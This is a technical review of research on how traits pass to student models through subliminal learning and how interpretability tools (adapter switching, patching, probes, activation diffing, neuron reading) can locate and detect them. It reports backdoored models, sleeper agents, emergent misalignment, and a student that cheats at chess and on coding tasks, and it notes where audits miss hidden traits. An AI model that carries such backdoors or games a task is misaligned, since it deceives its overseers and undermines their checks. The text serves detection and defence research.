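Activation patching replaces some of the activations in one run of a model with activations recorded in another run, then lets the rest of the computation continue. The two runs can use the same model or two models with the same architecture. If a clean model acquires the trait when given activations from a model that has it, those activations are enough to produce the trait. Copying in the other direction tests whether the trait depends on the activations that are replaced.

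The two tests can give different results. If two layers can each produce the trait on their own, copying either layer's output into a clean model will produce it, but repairing only one of them in the affected model will not remove it. An editor who wants to remove a trait therefore needs the repair test.

An activation depends on the computations in earlier layers, so a patch at layer 15 may carry the effect of a weight that changed at layer 3. Patching finds a place where the activations carry the trait, but fine-tuning may have changed the weights elsewhere.

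To test the weights themselves, Nief and colleagues switched adapters on for some tokens and off for others while the model ran. At token $t$, an adapted matrix becomes

$$W_t = W_0 + s_t\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA, \qquad s_t\in\{0,1\},$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix, $BA$ the adapter, $r$ its rank and $\alpha$ a constant that sets the size of the change. The experimenter can choose $s_t$ separately for each matrix, and so ask whether the adapters on one kind of component, in one range of layers, at one word, are enough to produce the trait.

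### Early feed-forward layers at the word "Qwen"

Nief and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They gave the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) to love a particular animal and had it generate 10,000 number sequences. They then trained the student on these sequences, using adapters on both its attention and its feed-forward matrices. The training examples included Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Finally, they asked the student 50 questions, 100 times each, and counted the answers that contained the animal's name.

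The untrained model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. A student with rank-32 adapters did so in 50.4%, but only if the test used the same system prompt as the training. With an empty system prompt the figure was 12.9%. The results for all combinations of three prompts, at rank 32, show how sharp the dependence is:

| Prompt in training | Wolf answers, tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
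|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The 12.9% looks like the rate at which these students name wolves when nothing triggers the trait, and is probably not a remnant of it. A student trained under the ChatGPT prompt named wolves at almost the same rate, 13.0%, when tested with an empty prompt.

If the prompt triggers the trait, the adapters should matter most at the prompt's own tokens, and the switching experiment confirmed this. The student kept most of its preference for cats or eagles when the adapters were on only at the word "Qwen", and lost nearly all of it when they were on everywhere else. Nief and colleagues then found that adapters on the feed-forward layers in the first half of the network, active only at "Qwen", were enough to recover the effect, as were those on the down-projections alone. The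 effect disappeared when all the other adapters were switched on instead. The researchers caution that this result does not rule out other locations, because some of the remaining adapters might produce the trait if others did not interfere with them.

They also looked at the shape of the change. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, called its singular value decomposition:

$$BA = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

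At ranks below 64, keeping only the first piece of each adapter recovered most of the trait, even though the discarded part was not negligible in size. The size $\sigma_i$ did not fall sharply after the first piece.

For a down-projection, the first piece has a simple interpretation. If $m$ is the vector of neuron strengths at some token, the adapter adds

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\sigma_1\,(v_1\cdot m)\,u_1$$

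to the layer's output. The vector $v_1$ determines which tokens trigger the change, and $u_1$ is the direction the layer then writes. This has the same form as a ROME edit, with "Qwen" in the place of the subject. A preference for wolves has no subject in the replies where it appears, but fine-tuning seems to have supplied one in the prompt. An editor who knew this could treat the trait much like a fact about Qwen and restore the old output for that one key. An editor who did not could still use a projection along $u_1$, but would need a separate $u_1$ for each adapted layer.

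Nief and colleagues compare the process to the way models recall facts. When a model reads a name, its early feed-forward layers add information about the named thing to the residual stream, and later layers use that information. The adapters may attach a liking for wolves to the name "Qwen" in the same way.

Activation patching suggests that the trait reaches the answer through attention, even in this case, which is the clearest one for feed-forward storage. Activations were copied from the student, with its adapters on and the Qwen prompt, into the model without adapters and with the ChatGPT prompt. Copying the outputs of the down-projections in the first half of the network reproduced the preference, and this worked at many positions in the prompt, not only at a model's name. It failed at the last token before the answer, so Nief and colleagues infer that attention has to carry the signal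 forward from an earlier token.

Students trained with an empty system prompt, and so without a name, could still acquire a preference for owls or wolves. In these students, the adapters had their effect at the chat-template tokens, the fixed markers that separate the turns of a conversation. The effect disappeared when training used no chat template. Nief and colleagues report that meaningless text is usually a weak trigger, as it was for wolves (10.8% at rank 32). For eagles, however, a prompt of machine-written gibberish gave 46.2% at the same rank, compared with 21.1% for the Qwen prompt, so a name does not always make a better trigger. In the successful cases, the student saw the same text in every training example and again in the test.

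### One early layer, and a vector in the residual stream

In a 2025 preprint, Simon Schrodi and colleagues had already found that training a single early layer was enough to transfer a preference from teacher to student. They also found that most of the teacher's numbers carry no information about its preference. That information is in a few divergence tokens, the places in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the student's training loss largely stops the transfer.

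*Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, a student poster by Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues, narrows this to the feed-forward matrices of layer 0, the first in the network. Rank-16 adapters on those matrices were sufficient for transfer, while adapters on the layer's attention matrices were not. The poster also uses the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if it were the final layer. The animal appeared in these probabilities at the marker that opens the user's turn, before any of the user's question. This fits well with Nief and colleagues' findings at the chat-template tokens. The poster gives no transfer rates for the two conditions, so it is not clear how complete the contrast was.

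The single-layer result did not carry over to a model that also processes images. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained a teacher to prefer pictures of pandas, then had it count geometric shapes and write numbers in a range that depended on the count. A student trained on those numbers, with adapters on all the language layers, chose the panda in 41.6% of tests, 9.9 percentage points more than its control. When they restricted the student's adapters to the first language layer, it chose the panda 2.6 percentage points less often than its control. They ran this check on only one model and one animal, but it shows that adapting the first layer alone is not always enough to pass on a trait.

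Blank and colleagues studied what the student learns rather than where the trait is stored. They compared the average shift that fine-tuning produced in the student's residual stream with the shift that the trait instruction produced in the teacher's. The directions of the two shifts grew steadily more similar during training, whereas the similarity was only about 0.1 for a student trained on numbers generated by an ordinary model. Adding the student's average shift to the model before fine-tuning produced the trait. Replacing the fine-tuned student's component along that direction with the original model's component removed more than half of the trait.

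This is compatible with early feed-forward storage, since down-projections that write the trait's direction at the start of the prompt would produce such a shift. It does not prove early storage, because a steering vector does not identify which matrix wrote it. In the 28-layer Qwen model, Blank and colleagues computed the student's vector at layer 10 and applied it at every layer.

They also asked why students acquire some preferences and not others. For 16 animals on each of three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B), they measured how strongly the teacher's vector could steer the untrained model and whether a student acquired the preference. In Qwen, the rank correlation between the two was 0.75. Steering could not make the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and no student learned to prefer them. After two passes through the data, peacocks seemed to be an exception,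 because steering worked well but the preference had not transferred. The preference did transfer after ten passes.

This suggests that much of an inherited preference is already in the base model before the student is trained on any numbers. The base model has a direction that makes it favour cats, and fine-tuning shifts the residual stream along it. The down-projection adapters that Nief and colleagues found could produce this shift. Removing the shift would restore the base model's behaviour, whereas erasing the direction would also remove whatever function it served in the base model.

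### Traits that travel through attention

*Beyond Owls* gives the strongest reason to doubt that inherited traits are stored in feed-forward layers in general. Some of its experiments restricted adapters to the attention matrices in both teacher and student, so no feed-forward weights changed, and several traits transferred better that way. In the letter-counting experiment, the base model answered 27.3% of questions correctly. The student reached 44.1% with adapters on all layers and 59.8% with adapters on attention only, even though the attention-only teacher was slightly less accurate than the all-layer teacher.

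The difference was larger for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The teacher learned to answer in French if a prompt included a female name, and then wrote number sequences containing no names or French. Three students with rank-8 attention adapters answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on prompts with male names. When teacher and student instead had rank-8 adapters on all their attention and feed-forward matrices, the rate never exceeded 1.0%. Raising the student's rank to 32 did not increase the rate, while rank-1 adapters on all these matrices gave a rate of 3.5%.

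These results show that a student can inherit a trait without any change to its feed-forward weights, but they don't establish that skills and backdoors are normally stored in attention. The comparison changed the teacher as well as the student, so the attention-only teacher may have produced more informative data. Attention-only adapters also have fewer trainable parameters, and the authors suspect that the backdoor transfers less strongly as that number grows. They describe attention-only training as unrealistic. In another of their experiments, which used adapters on all layers, a tendency to cheat at chess transferred to the student, which tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, against 10.9% for the base model. A frozen feed-forward layer also still responds to its input, so changes to attention can alter its output without altering its weights.

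The same experiments also show a limit of the steering-vector account. A single vector for letter counting, optimised on labelled examples and added to the output of one feed-forward layer at the last token of the prompt, raised accuracy to 48.8%. This was more than the student with all-layer adapters achieved but less than the attention-only student. For counts from 11 to 15, which were higher than any the teacher had trained on, the vector scored 0.0% and the attention-only student 11.1%. Several vectors might do better than one vector at one layer and one token. Still, removing one direction will probably remove less of a learned skill than of a preference such as a liking for cats.

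An exploratory experiment on bad medical advice separates the place where fine-tuning changed a model from the place where patching can repair it. The experimenter took a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had made harmful with a rank-1 adapter on a feed-forward down-projection. A search then patched activations from the clean model into the harmful one, choosing among 784 attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) and 224 slices of feed-forward layers. It settled on 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no feed-forward slices at all. On 36 new medical questions, an AI judge that did not know which model had written which answer gave these ratings:

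| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Harmful model with 17 heads patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Harmful model with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The most likely explanation is that the adapter adds a signal to the residual stream, and these heads read it and pass it on. Patching the heads blocks the signal but leaves the altered weights in place. This would fit with the finding by Nief and colleagues that patching at the last token failed, which also suggested that the signal starts in a feed-forward layer and needs attention to reach the answer.

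The evidence is thin because it comes from one training seed and a few dozen questions. The patch also shifted the model's scores on unrelated science questions far more than patching random heads did, although accuracy on those questions stayed at 100%. Part of the repair may therefore be a general change in how the model answers. On a Llama model with the same kind of training, a similar patch raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean version. These models learned from explicit bad advice rather than from a teacher's numbers, so the result applies to inherited traits only by analogy.

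### The trait or the training recipe

The evidence so far mostly suggests that a trait's location depends on the training recipe rather than on the trait itself. The system prompt determines the tokens at which the trait attaches, and the placement of the adapters determines which matrices can hold it. If the location depended on the trait, an inspector could learn once where preferences or backdoors are stored and look there in every model.

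The effect of rank also depends on the animal. Under the Qwen prompt, cats appeared most often in the answers of Nief and colleagues' students at rank 8, at 39.0%, and fell to 1.4% at rank 128. Eagles peaked at rank 128, with 71.9%. Transfer follows an inverted U, with little at very low or very high ranks. Feng and colleagues, using more data, found their strongest cat preference at rank 1, so even the position of the peak is not stable. The effect of the prompt also depends on the animal. The ChatGPT prompt that produced wolves in 95.7% of answers at rank 32 produced owls in 1.0%, no more than the untrained model.

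Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappears under full fine-tuning, where every weight can change, which is why their title calls subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also saw the effect disappear in all three of their models. If this held generally, the safeguard would only need to cover models trained with adapters. But when Blank and colleagues made teachers by adding strong steering vectors to the model instead of giving it an instruction, and generated ten times as many number sequences, students with full fine-tuning did acquire traits such as talking like a pirate, though less strongly than students with adapters. Full fine-tuning seems to weaken the transfer without ruling it out, and no one has mapped where the trait sits in a student trained that way.

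Studies also disagree on whether transfer depends on the optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into weight changes. Nief and colleagues got similar transfer from plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and from the more common AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, SGD failed even when they tuned it to reach a similar training loss. They attribute this to a small number of adapter weights with very large gradients, which overwhelm the weak signal that carries the trait. They also tried Nief and colleagues' setting but could not reproduce the success.

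Some evidence, however, suggests that the kind of trait matters. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, compared a preference for a single word with sycophancy, defined as a tendency to agree with a user's factual claims even when they are false. For both traits, the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, with the telltale words removed from the loss. The word preference passed through the word's neighbours, which are words whose rows in the model's output matrix point in similar directions. When Madl also removed those neighbours from the loss, the student's probability for the preferred word fell from 0.49 to 0.03. The same step hardly affected sycophancy, which fell from 63% to 59% of the teacher's effect.

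Madl then swapped parts between the sycophantic student and its base model. The student's body, meaning everything except the output matrix, kept the full behaviour when joined to the base model's output matrix. Joining the student's output matrix to the base model's body produced essentially no sycophancy. The body contains all the attention and feed-forward layers, so the experiment places sycophancy somewhere among them but does not identify which ones.

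The trait seems to determine what kind of signal has to pass from teacher to student, and the training recipe seems to determine which weights carry it. Separating the two effects properly would require giving students the same trait from the same data, with adapters on different components, and then running the switching experiment on each student. The poster's comparison of the two halves of layer 0 comes closest to this.

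Dependence on the recipe is less of a problem for the safeguard when the developer who trained the student uses it. The developer knows the system prompt, the chat template and the adapted matrices, and can switch the adapters off at chosen tokens. Someone who receives a finished model with the adapters merged into its weights has none of this information. A test under the wrong system prompt could also miss the trait entirely, as the wolf figures show.

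### Whether knowing the location helps an editor

This problem first arose in research on editing facts. ROME's designers had used causal tracing to justify editing the middle feed-forward layers. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested that reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For each fact, they compared how strongly tracing linked it to a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked. The tracing results were essentially no help in choosing the best layer to edit, and the researchers could change a fact by editing layers where tracing did not place it. They also tried other tasks, including erasing and amplifying facts. In one of these, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but which layer they edited predicted success far better.

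The result is less strange given that a layer can accept a new fact without having stored the old one. Nief and colleagues' patching experiment shows something similar for a trait, since the wolf signal worked at many positions where the adapters had never written it.

Later work on traits has found the same gap between where training makes a change and where an intervention affects behaviour. In the medical experiment, how much the adapter had changed a component barely predicted how much patching that component changed the model's behaviour (rank correlation −0.17). Madl found a clearer case with single-word preferences. When he joined the student's body to the original output matrix, much of the preference remained, with a probability of 0.48, so training had changed the body. Yet he could remove such a preference by editing the output matrix. With ten brand names as the preferred words,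 the student's average probability for the brand was 0.40. After he edited that word's row so that it no longer overlapped with its neighbours, the probability fell to 0.0003 or less, while a random edit of the same size had no effect.

The location does matter for full removal, however, because an edit downstream of the changed weights can stop a trait from affecting the answer while leaving its source intact. Tracing can suggest which weights were altered, but the editor still has to try the edit at each candidate location and test how much of the trait remains.

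## Experiments on reading a hidden trait from activations

A projection edit requires both the location and the direction of the trait. An editor can get the direction from a probe trained on labelled examples of the trait, or without labelled examples by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model. In one experiment, an AI agent used such a comparison to identify a student model's inherited preference for cats, with no hint of what to look for. However, the comparison seems to work best when the fine-tuning data are very uniform.

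### Training and testing a linear probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records an activation vector $x$ for each, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for texts with the trait ($y=1$) and close to 0 for the rest ($y=0$). The usual fit minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

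where the last term, called regularisation, discourages large weights. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new texts. New texts of a different kind make a harder test, because the probe may have learned a topic or a style of wording that happened to accompany the trait.

Many papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random example with the trait higher than a random example without it. Anthropic reported AUROC scores above 99% for probes on its "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave dangerously when a trigger appeared. The probes' training examples were generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes or no. They contained no information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour.

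A researcher can attach a probe to the neuron strengths $m$ inside a feed-forward layer, to the layer's output $W_{\text{down}}m$, or to the residual stream. Since

$$w\cdot(W_{\text{down}}\,m) = (W_{\text{down}}^{\top}w)\cdot m ,$$

every linear probe on the output is also a linear probe on the neurons. The reverse is not true. A feed-forward layer usually has more neurons than its output has numbers, so two patterns of neuron activity can differ without any difference in what the layer writes. A probe on the neurons could pick up such a difference even though no later layer ever receives it. A probe on the residual stream can also detect a trait that attention wrote.

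### Why a readable property may not be one the model uses

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists several reasons why an accurate probe may reveal little about what drives the model. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, later layers may not use the information, and a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by fitting noise.

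The formula for a probe fitted by least squares shows how noise can dominate even a linear probe. Along a direction that varies independently of the others, the fitted weight is

$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{s_i+\lambda},$$

where $c_i$ is the covariance between the activity and the property, and $s_i$ is the variance of the activity. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. Another barely varies at all, with a variance of 0.0001, and by chance has a covariance of 0.001. Without regularisation, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the direction that barely varies. With $\lambda=0.1$ they are 0.45 and 0.01. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that unregularised probes do favour directions the network does not use. It recommends choosing $\lambda$ by how well an intervention along the probe's direction works, rather than by how accurately the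 probe reads the property.

Even an ideal probe can give a poor direction for an edit. Suppose a trait adds $(1,0)$ to the activity, while unrelated variation moves both coordinates up or down together. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the unrelated variation. Removing the activity's component along the probe's direction, $(1,-1)$, turns the trait's contribution into $(0.5,0.5)$, so half of it remains along the original direction. The difference between the average activity with and without the trait is $(1,0)$, which is the right direction to remove.

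Experiments on real models found a similar gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into sparse-autoencoder features and removed groups of them to see which changed the model's behaviour. Removing features chosen partly by their activity changed it in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing those that best matched the probe's direction. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction built from Anthropic's questions, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user would not know the trigger.

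### Comparing a model with its base version

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method that does not require anyone to name the trait. Their Activation Difference Lens (ADL) runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 samples of web text, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions $j$, it averages the difference between the two residual streams in the middle layer:

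$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big[h^{\text{ft}}_{j}(x)-h^{\text{base}}_{j}(x)\big],\qquad N=10{,}000 .$$

The lens then interprets this vector in two main ways. The first, called Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt for repeating a token and records which tokens the model predicts. The second steers the model with the vector while it answers ordinary requests. For a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences, the predicted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply began with a "cozy cat coffee".

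The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six were emergently misaligned, and six had learned a game in which they hid a secret word. The cat model was the only case of subliminal learning, because the researchers knew of no other openly available model with a reliable inherited preference.

An agent based on GPT-5 received the lens's output and had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. In some conditions it could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. For comparison, a second agent saw ordinary answers instead of the lens's output. Another model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad topic, and 4 or more that it had found specific details.

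| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent identified the love of cats without sending any prompts. The safeguard needs this strong kind of reading, but the result comes from only one model. It is also a little surprising, because the wolf preference in Nief and colleagues' student models appeared only under the system prompt used in training. The lens read the cat model's activations on web text, so perhaps a shift too weak to change a model's answers can still be detected.

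Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset have something in common, so the model can reduce its loss by representing it all the time. To test this, they took the models fine-tuned on false facts and replaced the activity along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's activity. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

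If overfitting causes the traces, more varied data should weaken them, and it did. The researchers added unrelated text to 40,000 fine-tuning examples, and even one unrelated text for every ten examples made the traces much harder to read. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. One Llama model also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the drop, but this effect was much smaller in the other two models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace.

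This seriously limits the safeguard, because a developer would probably mix a teacher's output with other data. The mixing tests used false facts, so they do not show how quickly an inherited preference would become unreadable. *Diff Mining* (2026) similarly criticises ADL for needing a very salient signal. It proposes comparing the two models' next-token scores instead, where small differences among unlikely tokens can also be informative.

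Other methods put activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Agents that used these descriptions did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the technique to the difference between two models' activations. It named the secret word for most of the models that were hiding one, but did worse than ADL on emergent misalignment. It could read the difference at tokens that refer to the model itself, such as the marker for the assistant's turn. Nief and colleagues found that adapters attach a preference in a similar place.

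These results come from purpose-built models, and a method that works on one type may not work on another. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, found that results on models trained with synthetic documents often did not hold for models trained in other ways. It also notes that a new technique is not automatically an effective tool for an agent.

### Features that track emergent misalignment

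Researchers can also describe the difference between two models using a sparse autoencoder, whose features they can each interpret in advance. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained one with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code, ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased. They then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour.

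The strongest of these was a "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text it responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others responded to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. These characters also do other harmful things, which would explain why the misalignment spreads beyond the subject of the advice.

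The increase in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The test was not entirely independent, because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features. However, they report that a single misaligned model is enough to find the most relevant features.

The researchers also trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. When only 5% of either dataset was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

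An inspector would have to find the right feature without knowing the behaviour. Wang and colleagues tried part of this by ranking features on the fine-tuning data alone, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. They then steered with each feature to see which ones mattered, but this step still used a test for behaviour they already knew about. They describe their case as relatively easy because the misalignment was obvious and the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

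### A bias that the model holds but does not act on

It is unclear what it means to find a trait in a model that does not show it, as in the mixtures with 5% bad data. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (ICML 2026) describes a clearer case. It tests whether student models can inherit a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions, such as choosing C whatever the question. It reports transfer in seven of eight models, with shifts from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10.

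In Qwen2.5-7B, the bias corresponded to a direction in the late layers of the residual stream, and steering along it changed the model's choices. Leaving the divergence tokens out of training reduced the shift to a quarter of its size, which was within the noise. Phi-3-medium had a clean, controllable representation of the bias, but the bias did not appear in the letters it chose. The researchers conclude that behavioural tests alone cannot establish that a student model has inherited nothing.

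Phi-3-medium would pass a behavioural test but fail a test of its activations. Whether that failure counts as a false alarm depends on whether a different prompt or further training would make the model act on the bias. Methods that compare only the outputs of two models can instead miss a trait that is present. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tried two such methods on a version of Google's Gemma that secretly assumed its user was female. Both reported shorter and less detailed answers, a real side effect of the fine-tuning, but missed the assumption.

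Activation tests can also miss a change in behaviour. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents a quick test for altered safety training. One altered model, DarkIdol, behaved less safely, but the test missed the change because the patterns in the middle of the model's residual stream were intact. The test's developers regard this as a basic limit of safety tests that look only at activations.

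### Looking for the trait in the training data

Finding a trait in the data before training the student would save compute. One approach uses a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that represents a disposition such as liking dolphins. An inspector runs each training example through the base model and measures how far the activations extend along the vector. If a teacher's preference leaves a trace in the numbers it generates, those numbers should score higher than neutral ones.

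Boonbandansook and colleagues tried this with a vector built from the idea of liking dolphins, and it failed. The scores for dolphin numbers and neutral numbers had indistinguishable distributions, so a filter based on this vector would have no useful threshold. The title of *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests an explanation. If what passes from teacher to student has no meaning related to dolphins, the vector has little to detect in the numbers.

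The researchers could still use the same vector to create a preference. For animals where the preference had not transferred before, students trained on the highest-scoring half of the numbers came to like the animal, while training on the lowest-scoring half reduced the preference to below its starting level. The score therefore measures something a student can learn, even though it does not distinguish a teacher's own data. The trait may also be easier to detect in the trained student than in the data, since Blank and colleagues found that the student's residual stream moves towards the teacher's direction during fine-tuning.

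Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, had more success by averaging over the whole dataset. They ran every training example through the base model and averaged the hidden states at the last token to get a vector $\mathbf h_f^{l}$ for each layer $l$. They then added a multiple of it to the base model's activity,

$$\tilde a^{l} = a^{l}+\alpha\,\mathbf h_f^{l},$$

and asked the model for its favourite animal, leader or place. The answers serve as a prediction of what the model would say after training. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the target, for data that looked unrelated to it:

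| Target | Base model | After training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four targets. Its predictions were close for pandas and the UK but far too low for Reagan. It got the direction wrong for New York City, where training almost eliminated the preference. Training on ordinary data had the same effect on that preference, so the drop probably had little to do with a hidden bias. A keyword search of the data and a check by GPT-4o had both found nothing. The prediction took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for training.

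The choice of $\alpha$ is a weak point. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but an inspector who has not trained the model can't choose $\alpha$ this way, because they have no outcome to compare the predictions with. In the results for Reagan, the prediction was between 15% and 19% at $\alpha=1$ and between 17% and 22% at $\alpha=2$. At $\alpha=3$ it fell below 12%, because the model began to produce repetitive nonsense. The tests also used training examples only from the biased dataset, and the researchers expect a mixture with normal data to be harder.

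### Whether single neurons are a usable unit

If single feed-forward neurons had clear meanings, an inspector could list the neurons that became more active after fine-tuning and infer a trait from descriptions of them, without labels or an extra network. For years, most researchers thought this could not work because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to make unrelated concepts share neurons. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to separate these concepts.

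In Ye and colleagues' comparison, neurons scored almost as well as autoencoder features. The autoencoder also reproduced only about 70% of the variance in the feed-forward layer's output in Gemma 2 2B, so an inspector who relies on it misses the rest. Ye and colleagues also examined transcoders, networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer with simpler parts. Most of the transcoder's features had no similar counterpart among the layer's own neurons, and Ye and colleagues suggest that some may be artifacts of the transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

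In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been a misreading of the early evidence. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata warned that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single job, and presented it as a rough indication rather than a precise measurement.

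*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supplied more systematic evidence from another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised feed-forward blocks increased its loss by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions of neurons written by AI agents, a judge could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then applied the same 2.9% limit on increased loss to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so an inspector would have more neurons to read in larger models.

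In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. They estimated this contribution with the J-lens, which approximates how a change in a middle layer would alter the model's final state. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on texts about two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospels, and adds the name "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons were related to the fact.

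The evidence supports using neurons to read traits more than to edit them. If a single fact is spread over many neurons, a disposition probably is too, so switching off the few most obvious neurons may leave most of it in place. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons selected without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

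### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a company screens 10,000 models for a trait that 1% of them carry. Its probe is right 95% of the time, both for models with the trait and for models without it. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any rare trait. The probe correctly flags 95 of the 100 affected models. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 clean ones, which is 495 false alarms. The share of alarms that are true is

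$$\frac{0.95\times0.01}{0.95\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}=\frac{95}{590}\approx16\%.$$

An editor who acted on every alarm would edit about five clean models for each affected one, and risk damaging all of them. A second test with the same accuracy would raise the share of true alarms to about 78%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. Two probes on the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes, so a behavioural test or an intervention is a better second step. The share of true alarms also depends on the model's history. If half of the students trained on a suspect teacher's data carry the trait, 95% of the alarms among them are true.

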